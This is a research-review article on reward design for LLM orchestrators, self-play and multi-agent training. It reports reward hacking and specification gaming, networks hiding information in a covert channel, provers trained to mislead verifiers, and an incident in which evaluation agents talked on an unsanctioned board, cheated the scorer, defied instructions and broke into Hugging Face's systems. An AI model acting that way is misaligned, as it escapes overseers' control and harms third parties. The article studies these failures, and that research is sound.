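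AMRP's three factors don't depend on which partial reward matters most, so a trivial requirement that the model keeps failing would also gain weight. Designers can build in a fixed preference for one reward, but wrong answers still earn some reward for format and length.

### Paying for behaviour only when the answer is correct

A more direct remedy is to gate the behaviour rewards, counting them only if the answer is correct. The table applies both rules to the example with four rewards of 0.2. It also includes a quicker method that is less accurate but performs all four behaviours.

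| Method | Correct | Behaviours | Payments added | Payments gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful work | 40% | None | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Quick work | 30% | All four | 1.10 | 0.54 |
| No attempt | 0% | All four | 0.80 | 0 |

Gating removes the reward for not attempting the question, but it still favours quick work over careful work, which is right more often. If a correct answer earns 1 and the behaviours together add b, a less accurate method can earn a higher gated reward only if its accuracy is more than 1/(1 + b) times that of the more accurate method. Here b is 0.8, so accuracy could fall from 40% to no lower than about 22%.

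Verma replaced the five-part sum with a gradual gate:

F1 + F1 · σ(F1) · (grounding reward − penalties)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), so the multiplier is 0 for a wrong answer, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 when F1 is 1. The practical benefit over an abrupt gate is that partly correct answers receive some of the behaviour reward. Verma prefers this gate partly because it keeps the reward differentiable, but policy gradients don't differentiate the reward. The gate also multiplies the penalties, so a completely wrong answer incurs no extra penalty, however many searches the model made.

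Verma reports that the gate stopped the hacking. Training on the ungated sum didn't collapse but did worse, though Verma gives no figure for the difference. With the behaviour rewards removed and only F1 left, the model made many needless searches and its training collapsed, so Verma stopped the run at about step 600.

Li and colleagues provide better evidence for gating. Their method gives a reward of ½ for a correct answer, 1 for a correct answer that also earns the extra reward, and 0 for any wrong answer. In the brevity experiment, the 4-billion-parameter model scored about five percentage points lower with this method than with training on correctness alone, but its responses were 44% shorter. In the experiment with the faulty grader, the method matched training on correctness alone for both Qwen models. To choose which reward to use as the gate, Li and colleagues briefly train the model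 on each reward alone and pick the one that changes the model least, which was correctness every time. They acknowledge that a small change doesn't guarantee that a reward reflects what the designers want.

The gate must still give some reward for correctness alone. When only answers that were both correct and brief received a reward, the model went back to nine-token guesses. Few of its early solutions met both conditions, so long correct solutions received nothing while a lucky guess received the full reward.

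Gating also provides little guidance when correct answers are rare. If the model is right 40% of the time, only about 2% of groups of eight attempts contain no correct answer. If it is right 2% of the time, about 85% of groups contain none. With an all-or-nothing gate, every reward in such a group is zero, so the model learns nothing from it under GRPO, whereas adding the partial rewards together could at least have taught the format. For these cases Verma recommends training on worked examples first, giving partial credit or starting with easier questions.

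### Paying an orchestrator to use subagents

An orchestrator is a model that splits up a task and hands the pieces to other models, called subagents. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* identifies Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as the clearest public example of a model trained to do this. Moonshot AI reports that it can direct up to 100 subagents, but nobody has independently verified that figure.

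Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* defines the orchestrator's reward as

λ_1 · r_parallel + λ_2 · r_finish + r_perf

The last term, r_perf, rewards success on the whole task. With that term alone, the orchestrator may settle into doing everything itself, which Moonshot calls serial collapse. Delegation helps only if the orchestrator divides the work well, and it gets little useful feedback while learning to do this. The first term therefore rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents.

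That reward encourages the opposite failure, in which the orchestrator starts many subagents without meaningfully dividing the task. Moonshot AI calls this spurious parallelism and uses r_finish, a reward for the share of subtasks that subagents complete, to prevent it. But an orchestrator can raise its completion rate by assigning trivial subtasks. It could earn both extra rewards by having twenty subagents summarise the same page while it did the real work itself.

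Moonshot therefore gradually reduced λ_1 and λ_2 to zero during training, as OpenAI did with its Dota heroes' individual rewards. Unlike gating, this lets the extra rewards encourage delegation before the orchestrator has had much success. But the orchestrator can also game them during that period, and some of the habits it learns may persist after the rewards are gone. If useless subagents don't affect the result, r_perf won't train the orchestrator to stop using them.

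Only the orchestrator learned during this training. The technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), says that the subagents were frozen and their actions were excluded from the training objective. According to Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.5*, the subagents were copies of the model from earlier points in training. If the orchestrator and subagents had learned together, a wrong answer could have come from bad delegation or bad execution, and a right answer would not have shown that every subagent had done well. The Prompt Engineering Guide adds that noisy, infrequent rewards can make joint training unstable.

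Freezing the subagents makes them part of the orchestrator's environment, so they have no rewards of their own to game. Freezing them doesn't stop the orchestrator from gaming r_parallel and r_finish, and a subagent's mistakes still make the orchestrator's reward noisy. The subagents also can't learn from the work they receive, so they keep their current weaknesses and the orchestrator learns to delegate to them as they are.

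An ungated sum of rewards doesn't always cause a collapse. In *Small Model as Master Orchestrator*, Yuan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) added rewards of up to 1 each for accuracy, format, diversity and efficiency. Half of the diversity reward was for making enough parallel calls and half was for using enough different tools, whether or not they helped. A run with a wrong answer could earn 3 out of 4, as much as a correct run that met neither diversity target. The trained orchestrator still performed well on several benchmarks. Its reinforcement learning lasted only 50 steps, after training on successful examples, and the researchers had removed questions that a larger model always got right or always got wrong. Correct answers were therefore probably common enough for the accuracy reward to compete with the rewards that were easier to earn.

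### Parallel work without progress

Orchestrators in current products often start subagents that don't help. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the coding agents Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code on 354 tasks, with and without subagents, for a total of 2,124 runs. With subagents, the three products used between 1.41 and 3.31 times as many tokens. The average running time also rose in 14 of the 15 combinations of product and benchmark, although saving time is a main reason to work in parallel.

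The extra work by subagents often brought no improvement. Claude Code completed 11.9 percentage points fewer tasks with subagents, and Kimi Code also did significantly worse. Codex completed 2.3 points more, which could be due to chance. Subagents were more useful on the longest projects, where Claude Code's success rate rose from 7.1% (two tasks) to 21.4% (six tasks). On short bug fixes, its success rate fell from 83% to 59%.

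The researchers read all 1,062 runs with subagents switched on and found coordination failures in 650 of them. The most common failure, with 154 cases, was splitting work among so many subagents that too little time or computation remained for essential steps. In another 47 cases, the work only looked parallel because the critical part still ran in sequence. In 13 cases, the main agent failed to use subagents' finished results.

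In one run, Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild a program for processing biological sequences. Its main agent started 20 subagents within 11 seconds and then waited for all of them to finish. Two reported finishing before the deadline cut off the other 18. The main agent never got to combine or check the work, and the program passed 92 of 440 tests.

This resembles spurious parallelism, but the study observed the products in use and did not trace the failures to training. The public documents for Codex and Claude Code don't disclose whether their developers used reinforcement learning to teach coordination. Some failures may come from the surrounding software, such as Kimi Code's, which makes the main agent wait until a batch finishes.

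## Components that judge or teach one another

Most partial rewards come from fixed rules, but a component's reward can also depend on a second component that is still learning. The two can then adapt to each other and raise their scores in ways neither could alone.

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, describe an early case. They trained two networks on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, M, turned photographs into maps, and the other, P, turned maps into photographs. Two further networks checked whether the results looked real. Training also penalised the translators when a picture came back changed from a round trip:

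‖P(M(x)) − x‖ + ‖M(P(y)) − y‖

Here x is a photograph and y is a map. The penalty was meant to make M put the photograph's content into the visible features of the map. An ordinary map leaves out roof colours and single trees, so it can't contain enough information to rebuild the photograph, but the networks rebuilt it anyway. In one case, the map showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots as solid grey, and P still restored the dots.

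M had hidden the missing details in faint, fine-grained variations that P had learned to decode. Noise of about three brightness levels out of 256, too faint to see, changed the rebuilt photograph almost as much as stronger noise did. Saving the map as a compressed JPEG also destroyed the reconstruction. As training went on, smaller and smaller changes to a map were enough to make P produce a chosen photograph, so P was becoming more sensitive to the kind of signal M produced.

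This is collusion in the sense that two components coordinated through a channel their designers didn't intend. Both networks were reducing the same penalty, so the fault was a gap in the specification. Adding noise to the maps during training might have prevented this, although the networks could have learned a code that survived the noise. Chu and colleagues suggested giving the maps an extra channel for the missing information, so that the networks wouldn't need to hide it.

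The risk depends on how the two rewards are related. Both components may gain from agreement, as the translators did, or one may gain from the other's mistakes. One component may also set the tasks the other learns from. In each case the designers need an outside check that training doesn't change, such as a set of known answers or a program that runs the model's code.

### Why developers train components together

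Training one component at a time would make this kind of mutual adaptation harder, but can also prevent useful cooperation. *MAPoRL2* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025) simulated a game in which agents choose each turn between contributing to a joint solution and working independently. Contributing earns less at first, but enough contributions lead to a higher reward for everyone. An agent trained with a fixed partner that contributed 50% to 70% of the time tended to avoid contributing, while two agents that adapted to each other contributed far more often.

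Park and colleagues then trained language models to debate the answers to questions. A verifier, trained to estimate the probability that an answer is correct, scores every answer. An agent's reward depends on its own score and on the scores of all the agents' later answers. With two rounds and no discounting, the reward for a first answer is

½ · (its own score + the average score in round two)

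This gives agents a reason to help one another, but only to the extent that the verifier is right. Suppose it gives 0.9 to a fluent wrong answer and 0.6 to a correct one. An agent then earns more by persuading everyone of the wrong answer. Agreement among the agents doesn't protect against this, because the same verifier scores them all.

### An Actor, a Judge and an Editor

In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to play three roles. The Actor translates a planning task from English into a formal description. A conventional program, the solver, then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. The Judge predicts whether the solver will succeed. The Editor uses the solver's error messages to repair a failed description up to five times.

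Let b_0 be 1 if the solver finds a plan for the Actor's first description within 60 seconds, and 0 otherwise. Let b_T be the same for the final description after T repairs, and let s be the Judge's score, between 0 and 1. The rewards are

Actor: b_0 + 0.3 · s

Editor: b_T − 0.1 · T

Training adjusts the Judge so that s predicts b_0, with an extra penalty for confidently predicting success when the solver fails.

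The solver provides an outside check, but only on the formal description, not on whether that description matches the English task. Suppose the task is to put block A on block B and block B on block C. If the Actor leaves out the second requirement, the solver finds a shorter plan and reports success. The Actor receives its reward, and the Judge is right if it predicted success. The Editor also has an incentive to drop requirements, since deleting a goal that the solver couldn't reach earns it 0.9 after a single repair.

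Zhang and colleagues measured this with a separate checker, used only for evaluation, that compared goals, objects and actions with a reference version of each task. The table shows averages over four planning domains. Drift is the share of solved descriptions that misrepresent the task.

| Method | Solved | Solved and faithful | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM+P, without training | 35.5% | 28.3% | 20.4% |
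| Training on the solver's verdict alone | 39.8% | 25.6% | 35.7% |
| The new system without its Judge | 44.1% | 29.4% | 33.3% |
| The full system | 70.8% | 66.3% | 6.4% |

LLM+P is an earlier method that prompts a model, here GPT-4o, to write the formal description. A model trained only on the solver's verdict solved more tasks than LLM+P but solved fewer of them faithfully, as one would expect from a specification gap.

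The rise from 35.5% to 70.8% involves a change of model as well as method. A closer comparison is with the same Qwen model, untrained, repairing its own descriptions using the solver's messages and the same limit of six solver calls. It solved 49.8% of tasks, 37.5% of them faithfully, so the full system still had a large lead.

It is less clear why the Judge should reduce drift. Zhang and colleagues prove that the best possible Judge repeats the solver's verdict. The Actor would then receive 1.3 for a solved description and 0 for any other, which is the solver's reward on a different scale. The Judge can therefore discourage drift only if it errs by giving lower scores to solved descriptions that misrepresent the task.

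The trained Judge gave faithful solved descriptions an average score of 0.76, unfaithful solved ones 0.48 and unsolved ones 0.19. Perhaps it scored the unfaithful solved descriptions lower because descriptions that distort a task tend to resemble those that fail.

With these scores, the Actor earns about 1.23 for a faithful success, 1.14 for an unfaithful one and 0.06 for a failure. If an unfaithful description always succeeds, a faithful one earns more on average only if it succeeds over 93% of the time, so the reward still favours distorting harder tasks. The Judge's bonus therefore seems too small to explain the low drift by itself, although the scores come from the finished system and the gaps between them may have been larger during training.

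### Does sharing weights limit gaming?

Zhang and colleagues also argue that using one model for all three roles leaves less room for reward hacking. The roles share about 95% of the parameters, and each has about 1.67% to itself. Let J be the Actor's expected reward and C the expected correctness of its descriptions. The direction in parameter space that raises the reward most, beyond what greater correctness accounts for, is

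∇J − a · ∇C

where a is a positive constant. The theorem treats the entries of this vector as independent random numbers with standard deviation σ. A vector with d such entries has a length of about σ√d, which is also the most that a step of length 1 can gain.

An Actor with its own model of P parameters can gain about σ√P by gaming. For a shared model, the theorem covers only changes that do not affect the Judge or the Editor, and it assumes that every change to the shared weights affects at least one of them. That leaves only the Actor's h private parameters, so the gain is at most about σ√h. If h is 1.67% of P, this is roughly an eighth of the gain with separate models.

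The theorem thus covers only changes that leave the Judge as it is, but training can change the Judge too. As with the planner and executor that shared one model, an update that raises the Actor's reward can also change how the Judge scores descriptions. With separate models, the Actor's training can't alter the Judge's weights, so the Actor can game its reward only by learning to write descriptions that the Judge scores too highly. Sharing weights may restrict some forms of gaming, but it also allows gaming through changes to the Judge.

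This effect may be mild. PPO, the training method, doesn't differentiate the reward, so the Actor's training changes the Judge only as a side effect and could lower the score as easily as raise it. The Judge's own training then pulls the score back towards the solver's verdict. But that verdict is 1 for a description that is solvable and unfaithful, so the Judge's training won't correct its score for such a description if it drifts upwards.

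One ablation compares shared weights with three separate 7-billion-parameter models on Mystery BlocksWorld, a domain that disguises the names of objects and actions. The shared model solved 71.0% of tasks and the separate models solved 0.0%. Zhang and colleagues consider this consistent with their theorem, but a system that had learned to game the solver would have solved many tasks unfaithfully. The separate models failed to learn the task at all, and drift can't be measured without solved descriptions.

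The other ablations don't resolve the question. In the same experiment, the system without a Judge also solved 0.0% of tasks, yet a different table gives it a faithful success rate of 13% on the same domain. The two figures can't both be right for the same setup. A better test would apply only the Actor's updates and check whether the Judge's scores changed on a fixed set of descriptions. It would also help to compare the drift of shared and separate models that solve similar numbers of tasks.

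### Provers that try to fool a verifier

Designers can also train a judge against a component that earns reward for fooling it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using school maths problems with known answers. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a smaller one, the verifier, scores how likely each solution is to be correct. The researchers instruct the prover to play either a helpful or a sneaky role. The prover earns reward for convincing solutions, which must be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky one.

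A solution that suits the role must always earn more than one that doesn't, and among solutions that suit the role, a more convincing one must earn more. For example, designers could give 1 + v to a solution that suits the role and 0 to any other, where v is the verifier's score between 0 and 1.

Training alternates between the two models. First the verifier learns to tell correct from incorrect solutions, using a balanced mixture of solutions from provers of earlier rounds. Then the prover learns to convince the new verifier.

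Gaming here means convincing the verifier of a wrong answer. The prover is trained to do this in its sneaky role, and the wrong solutions that succeed become training examples for the next verifier. The known answers, which come from outside both models, determine which solutions earn reward in each role. The verifier also learns from these answers instead of from the prover's claims.

The sneaky role should also make collusion harder. Suppose the helpful role starts to use a certain phrase in correct solutions and the verifier learns to score solutions higher when they contain it, much as P learned to read M's hidden signal. The sneaky role can then raise its reward by using the phrase in wrong solutions. In the next round, the phrase appears in both correct and wrong solutions, so the verifier learns to ignore it.

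Kirchner and colleagues analyse an idealised game in which the verifier commits to a strategy first and a prover can be any function from problems to solutions. They prove that an equilibrium exists exactly when the helpful prover's solutions are always correct and accepted, and no prover can get a wrong solution accepted. Real training reaches such an equilibrium only approximately.

In the experiments, the verifiers became harder to fool over successive rounds. People working under time pressure also became better at judging the helpful role's solutions, even though training used only the small verifier's scores. However, they became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky role's solutions, so the training had also made the model better at misleading people when instructed to. The helpful role was less accurate than a prover trained only for correctness, and the researchers call this loss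 of accuracy a legibility tax.

Kirchner and colleagues left training without known answers to future work. *SPELL* (2025), a later system with a questioner, a responder and a verifier, shows why such training is difficult. When its developers trained the verifier only to match the majority of its own votes, it could reinforce its own mistakes, a failure they call "verifier self-delusion". They prevented this by training it to agree with rule-based rewards on questions that rules could check. The method relies on the verifier's improved judgement carrying over to other questions.

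### Proposers that set tasks for a solver

In many recent self-play systems, a proposer writes tasks and a solver attempts them. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained one model in both roles without human-written tasks. The proposer writes short programs and inputs. A code executor checks that the programs run, works out the correct answers and grades the solver. One version of the 7-billion-parameter model improved by an average of 10.9 points on mathematics benchmarks.

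The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. If r is the share of its attempts that succeed, the proposer earns

0 if r = 0 or r = 1, and 1 − r otherwise

Although the two roles share weights, each reward applies only to the text its role produced. The solver therefore has no direct incentive to fail in order to raise the proposer's reward.

The proposer's reward is meant to favour tasks from which the solver can learn, but it depends only on how often the solver succeeds. Suppose the solver makes eight attempts at each task. A task that it can solve half the time earns the proposer about 0.50 on average. A long calculation that the solver can't do, but whose answer must be one of eight numbers, earns about 0.53 on average, because the solver guesses correctly one time in eight. If the solver never learns to do better than guess, tasks like this keep earning the proposer the same reward indefinitely.

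In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) observed a proposer drifting in a similar way over a long run. Their solver proved theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every proof, and the aim was to solve as many of 3,323 fixed problems as possible. For each unsolved problem, the proposer wrote a related, simpler one. The proposer's reward was 1 − r, except that it was zero for problems the solver never solved and for the easiest 30%.

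The proposer gradually learned to write long statements that joined many alternatives with "or". These made up over 80% of its problems, compared with less than 10% of the original problems. The solver had more solvable problems to train on but made less progress on the fixed set. The proposer and solver had separate weights, so this drift didn't depend on weight sharing.

Bailey and colleagues countered it with a third component, the Guide, which scored each new problem for relevance and clarity. The proposer's reward was then the Guide's score multiplied by the difficulty reward. The Guide was a copy of the original model, briefly trained on formatting and then frozen. Its instructions also relied on a good deal of human judgement, since the researchers had read the problems from a long test run and revised the instructions to penalise the flaws they found.

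With the Guide, the statements stayed similar in length and form to the original problems. The solver benefited modestly. From curves fitted to the results, the researchers predicted that it would eventually solve 67.1% of the fixed problems with the Guide and 65.5% without it, though they treat differences below 1.1 points with caution. When they removed the Guide and stopped showing the proposer the unsolved problems, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

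Freezing the proposer also prevented drift, but the solver soon mastered the kinds of problem the proposer wrote. Freezing it led to worse results than training it without the Guide, so even a proposer that games its reward can be worth training. Bailey and colleagues expect that harder problems will require a Guide that learns too. A Guide that learns could also drift.

Lean's proof checker is about as reliable as a source of reward can be, but it checks only the solver's work. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) describes formal verification of programs as a reward signal that models can't exploit. That may be true of the solver's reward, but a valid proof doesn't show that the task was worth setting. The same study found that self-play also depended on varied questions of suitable difficulty.

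Proposers can also drift towards easy tasks. In *SPELL*, the questioner tended to repeat trivial questions about the same document unless it was given a record of its earlier questions and told to write harder ones. *CompassPlay* (2026) instead changes the proposer's reward to depend on where a task moves the solver rather than on how hard the task is.

### Filtering tasks before training

For tasks with no reliable check on the answer, *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) rewards the solver for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. The solver may therefore learn to agree on a wrong answer. If nine of sixteen attempts give the same wrong answer and seven give the right one, this rule rewards the nine wrong ones.

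*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar reward in a system where one 4-billion-parameter Qwen model acted as both the proposer, which wrote Python programs, and the solver, which predicted their output. The solver made sixteen attempts at each program, and each attempt received a reward equal to the fraction of the sixteen that gave the same answer. The proposer's reward was 1 minus the solver's accuracy, measured against either the program's real output or the output the proposer had claimed.

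The researchers also varied which tasks entered training. A filter, which they call a gate, admitted a program only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. The solver's accuracy was about 14% before training, and the table shows its accuracy afterward.

| Solver's reward | Proposer's reference | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Real output | 71% | 0.2% |
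| Correctness | Claimed output | Not tested | 0.6% |
| Agreement | Real output | 67% | 0.2% |
| Agreement | Claimed output | 67% | 0.7% |

Without the filter, the solver rewarded for agreement learned to give the same wrong answer on every attempt. Within about 200 steps, its reward was close to 1 and its accuracy close to 0. The formula also gives the proposer its maximum reward when every answer is wrong, so neither role's reward created an incentive to leave this state.

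Checking the proposer's tasks against real outputs made the collapse faster. Pu and colleagues attribute this to the proposer writing cleaner programs, which made it easier for the solver's attempts to converge. Checking one component against real outputs can therefore speed up a failure in another component that has no such check.

The solver rewarded for correctness failed for a different reason. The proposer began to write programs whose output varied between runs or depended on how Python displayed numbers, so the grades became uninformative. When the researchers replaced Python with a small language whose programs always return a single whole number, this solver stayed near its starting accuracy of 53% even without the filter. The solver rewarded for agreement still fell to 38% or 18%, depending on the proposer's reference.

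Pu and colleagues conclude that filtering tasks matters more than improving the reward. Their results support this for programs, where a computer can reject bad tasks with little computation. But the filter is itself a check from outside the system, and designers would need a different one for essays or research plans. The filter also tests only whether a task has a definite answer, and Bailey and colleagues' convoluted theorems would have passed such a test.

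When the filter admitted just 5% of the invalid programs, the gap between the solver's agreement reward and its accuracy on training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on separate test tasks barely changed. When it admitted 40%, accuracy at predicting outputs fell to 0.4%. Designers who watched only an average over several kinds of test would have missed this collapse, because that average was still slightly above its starting value.

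The strict filter gave the best results, but it didn't keep the solver improving indefinitely. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered the pool, mostly because few were still of suitable difficulty for the solver. Loosening the filter to 5% after 150 steps led to an accuracy of 48% by step 500, compared with 69% for the strict filter. Pu and colleagues suggest adding new tasks from outside the system instead.

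## What agents carry over from team training

After training, a model is deployed in settings where its training reward no longer applies. An agent trained in a team may work alone, or beside copies of itself that each have a separate task. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that developers would begin training agents to cooperate instead of prompting them to. If that happens, it will be more important to know which behaviors agents keep from such training.

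In a new setting, an agent might pursue whatever reward it expects there, or it might repeat the behavior that training reinforced even if that behavior no longer earns a reward. The difference matters most when an agent can give up its own score to help others. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents appeared to do this, but OpenAI has not published how it rewarded them during training.

### Reward as an aim and as reinforcement

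Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that training shapes a model without making reward its aim. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. When the task is to eat pizza, a reward optimizer would skip the pizza if eating it meant missing the reward. An agent can meet this definition without explicitly representing reward.

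Turner's argument applies to policy-gradient methods such as PPO, where the reward only scales the update. The network doesn't need reward as an input, so it can learn to act well without representing it.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known example of an agent that earned reward for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Seeking coins, seeking reward and running right all looked the same during training, so they could be distinguished only on a level with the coin somewhere else.

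The main reply to Turner is that reinforcement can produce a model that aims for reward. *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum discussion of his essay, credits the writer Gwern with the view that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. One argument for this is that policy gradient training can produce a second learner or planner inside the network. Suppose developers train a model on thousands of tasks with different graders. A model that works out what each grader accepts will earn more reward than one with fixed habits, so training reinforces that behavior. This is consistent with Turner's account of how reward acts on the network, but not with the result he expected.

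Højmark and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and Apollo Research, measured how far one model had gone in this direction. They trained two copies of it on invented articles and textbooks. One copy read that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The other copy read the reverse. The measure, which they call the grader gap, is

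(share of list comprehensions from the first copy) − (share from the second copy)

If the first copy used them 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the leadership would have a negative gap.

The researchers applied this to successive versions of a model from a training run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training, whether the opposing authority was the leadership, the user or a fictional EU regulation. When the documents set two of these authorities against each other, the gap stayed near zero.

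The same pattern appeared in a test of honesty, in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then could finish its task only by using it. What the model had read about graders had much more influence on whether a late version kept its promise than on whether an early version did.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning made the model more responsive to its beliefs about graders. It doesn't show that the model valued reward for its own sake, since the measure also counts a model that pleases graders for some further purpose. The size of a gap also has to be judged by comparison. One of OpenAI's open models had a gap of 33 points before Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained it to hack rewards, and 86 points afterwards.

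Reward hacking alone wouldn't show whether a model considers what the grader wants. A model may skip difficult software tests simply because skipping them earned reward in training.

### The Hugging Face incident

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes a reward-seeker as a model that cares only about the reward for its current actions, so copies of it have no common goal. An agent that risks its own score to help other agents is therefore hard to explain as a simple reward-seeker. However, according to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, several similar motives are about as plausible as simple reward-seeking.

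The agents in the July incident were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit particular flaws in software. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but many found an unsanctioned message board and began to cooperate. Some later broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack. About 95% of the attackers were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

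Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. An agent that can't earn a score honestly has little to lose by cheating or by helping another agent.

This was an evaluation, so the agents' habits must have come from earlier training. OpenAI searched the records of that training and found that cheating became more common over time. In one case, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a positive reward, which made similar behaviour more likely in future. This is a specification gap, because the training score counted a copied answer as a success.

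OpenAI also found that agents had occasionally improvised ways to collaborate during training, even without an official tool for it, and that training had reinforced this behaviour. In one of the runs behind the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, but more serious cases, such as an agent sharing data it wasn't supposed to, rose sharply.

The pattern fits better with training that reinforced only the exchanges that helped agents finish their tasks than with training that simply made them more talkative, which should have raised the overall rate too. But OpenAI searched the agents' written reasoning for signs of collaboration, so its figures could leave out agents that collaborated without writing about it.

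OpenAI believes that the habit generalised from training with its collaboration tool, which lets agents delegate work and exchange information. That is plausible, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it rewarded agents using the tool, which is the detail that matters most here. The reward could have depended on each agent's own results, the group's total or the result of whichever agent was directing it. OpenAI also had Wijk and colleagues remove some information about how it trained the research model.

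### Agents that risked their own scores

Some of the agents' experiments to learn how the scorer worked could make the agent running them fail its own task. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents volunteered to run them anyway. One reasoned that an experiment would produce evidence only after the agent's own run had ended, and that running it would be altruistic.

Many of these agents thought they had little left to lose, because they had seen an answer obtained by a forbidden route and believed the scorer would disqualify them for it. One still had a very large budget and worried that stopping early would forfeit its chance. It agreed after other agents pressed it to go ahead, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero."

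Agent 49903 made the opposite choice. It had proposed one of the experiments and set one up near the end of its run, but then judged that the risk to its task outweighed what the others would learn, and removed the experiment before submitting. Another agent promised to take part in a different experiment, then tried to postpone it. It apparently gave in when a third agent reminded it of the promise and of how many agents would benefit.

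Most help required less sacrifice than this. Agents often shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and the investigators noticed none that used others' work without contributing its own. But when the investigators classified why 100 agents had joined the attack during its busiest hour, they found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent, and only 21 mentioned helping peers or returning favours. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators didn't have time to check the classifications in detail.

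They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and warn that it made errors and tended to adopt the agents' perspective. That could make the agents look more generous than they were.

Even so, the agents' beliefs about the scorer clearly affected what they did, which is how Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking. The agents had worked out how to produce answers that OpenAI's real scorer would have accepted, but many kept looking for ways to satisfy a stricter check that didn't exist. Reward-seeking explains why the agents cooperated on cheating, since a general method would have helped each of them, but not why an agent with a chance of success would give up that chance. A model can seek reward in most situations and still have habits of cooperation that sometimes reduce its reward.

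### Three explanations

The explanation that fits sacrifice most directly is that OpenAI trained groups of agents on the sum of their scores. Suppose five agents have separate tasks, and one of them can run an experiment that ruins its own submission but raises each of the other four agents' chances of success by 3 percentage points. If it has a 5% chance of solving its own task, the experiment changes the expected total by

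4 × 0.03 − 0.05 = +0.07

Training on the total would reinforce the experiment, while training on the agent's own score would discourage it. If the agent had a 60% chance of success, the experiment would lower the total by 0.48, so both rewards would discourage it. Training on the total should therefore lead agents to sacrifice their own scores mainly on hard tasks, especially when many other agents benefit. It should also lead them to help without being asked.

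Piche and colleagues found some evidence that habits from team training carry over. Their models trained on summed payoffs stayed generous even to greedy opponents. The opponents were new but the game was the same, so the result doesn't show how far this generosity would extend to other tasks. OpenAI also used shared reward to train its Dota heroes, but that doesn't show how it trains language models.

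If OpenAI did use summed reward, that may have made the incident worse. Giving each agent the group's total closes the gap between its own reward and the group's, but it also gives the agents more reason to help one another, including to cheat when the scorer accepts bad answers.

A second explanation, learned obedience, is that the agents had learned to follow instructions from other agents. An orchestrator may give a subagent a small piece of a task without explaining how it fits in. If training then rewards the subagent based on the orchestrator's result, the subagent earns reward by reliably doing its piece, even without understanding the whole task. It might later treat an unfamiliar agent's request as an assignment. This could lead to sacrifice even if training never rewarded group totals, because a subagent normally has no score of its own to protect.

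This explanation works only if developers train the subagents. Moonshot AI kept Kimi K2.5's subagents frozen, so the orchestrator's reward could not have taught them obedience. OpenAI hasn't disclosed its approach. One of its researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain settings, which might have led them to treat messages on the board as instructions.

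Obedience would explain why pressure from other agents worked and why a few coordinators could direct so many others. It doesn't explain 49903 as well, since that agent came up with its experiment without being asked. The agents also broke explicit instructions to use only the specified flaw in each task while following requests from unfamiliar agents. So the habit would have to be something narrower than obeying instructions, such as prioritizing recent requests from other agents over the original task.

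The remaining possibility is that cooperation generalised without any group reward. An agent rewarded only for its own result can still learn to share information if its partners share theirs in return. It might then keep sharing with agents that can't reciprocate, much as the coin agent kept running right.

This explanation accounts better for the large amount of help that required giving up little than it does for sacrifice. Training on individual payoffs made Piche and colleagues' models greedy, so habits of sharing should weaken as helping requires giving up more, except when an agent thinks its own score is already lost. Many of the agents that took risks thought this. The strongest evidence against this explanation would be an agent that gave up a good chance of success without anyone pressing it to. In Wijk and colleagues' examples, most of the agents that made large sacrifices either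 thought they had failed or were recruited by others.

### How Anthropic's agents behaved

Strong models from other developers do not always cooperate as readily. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several experiments in which its Claude models did not, which suggests that cooperation does not come automatically with greater ability.

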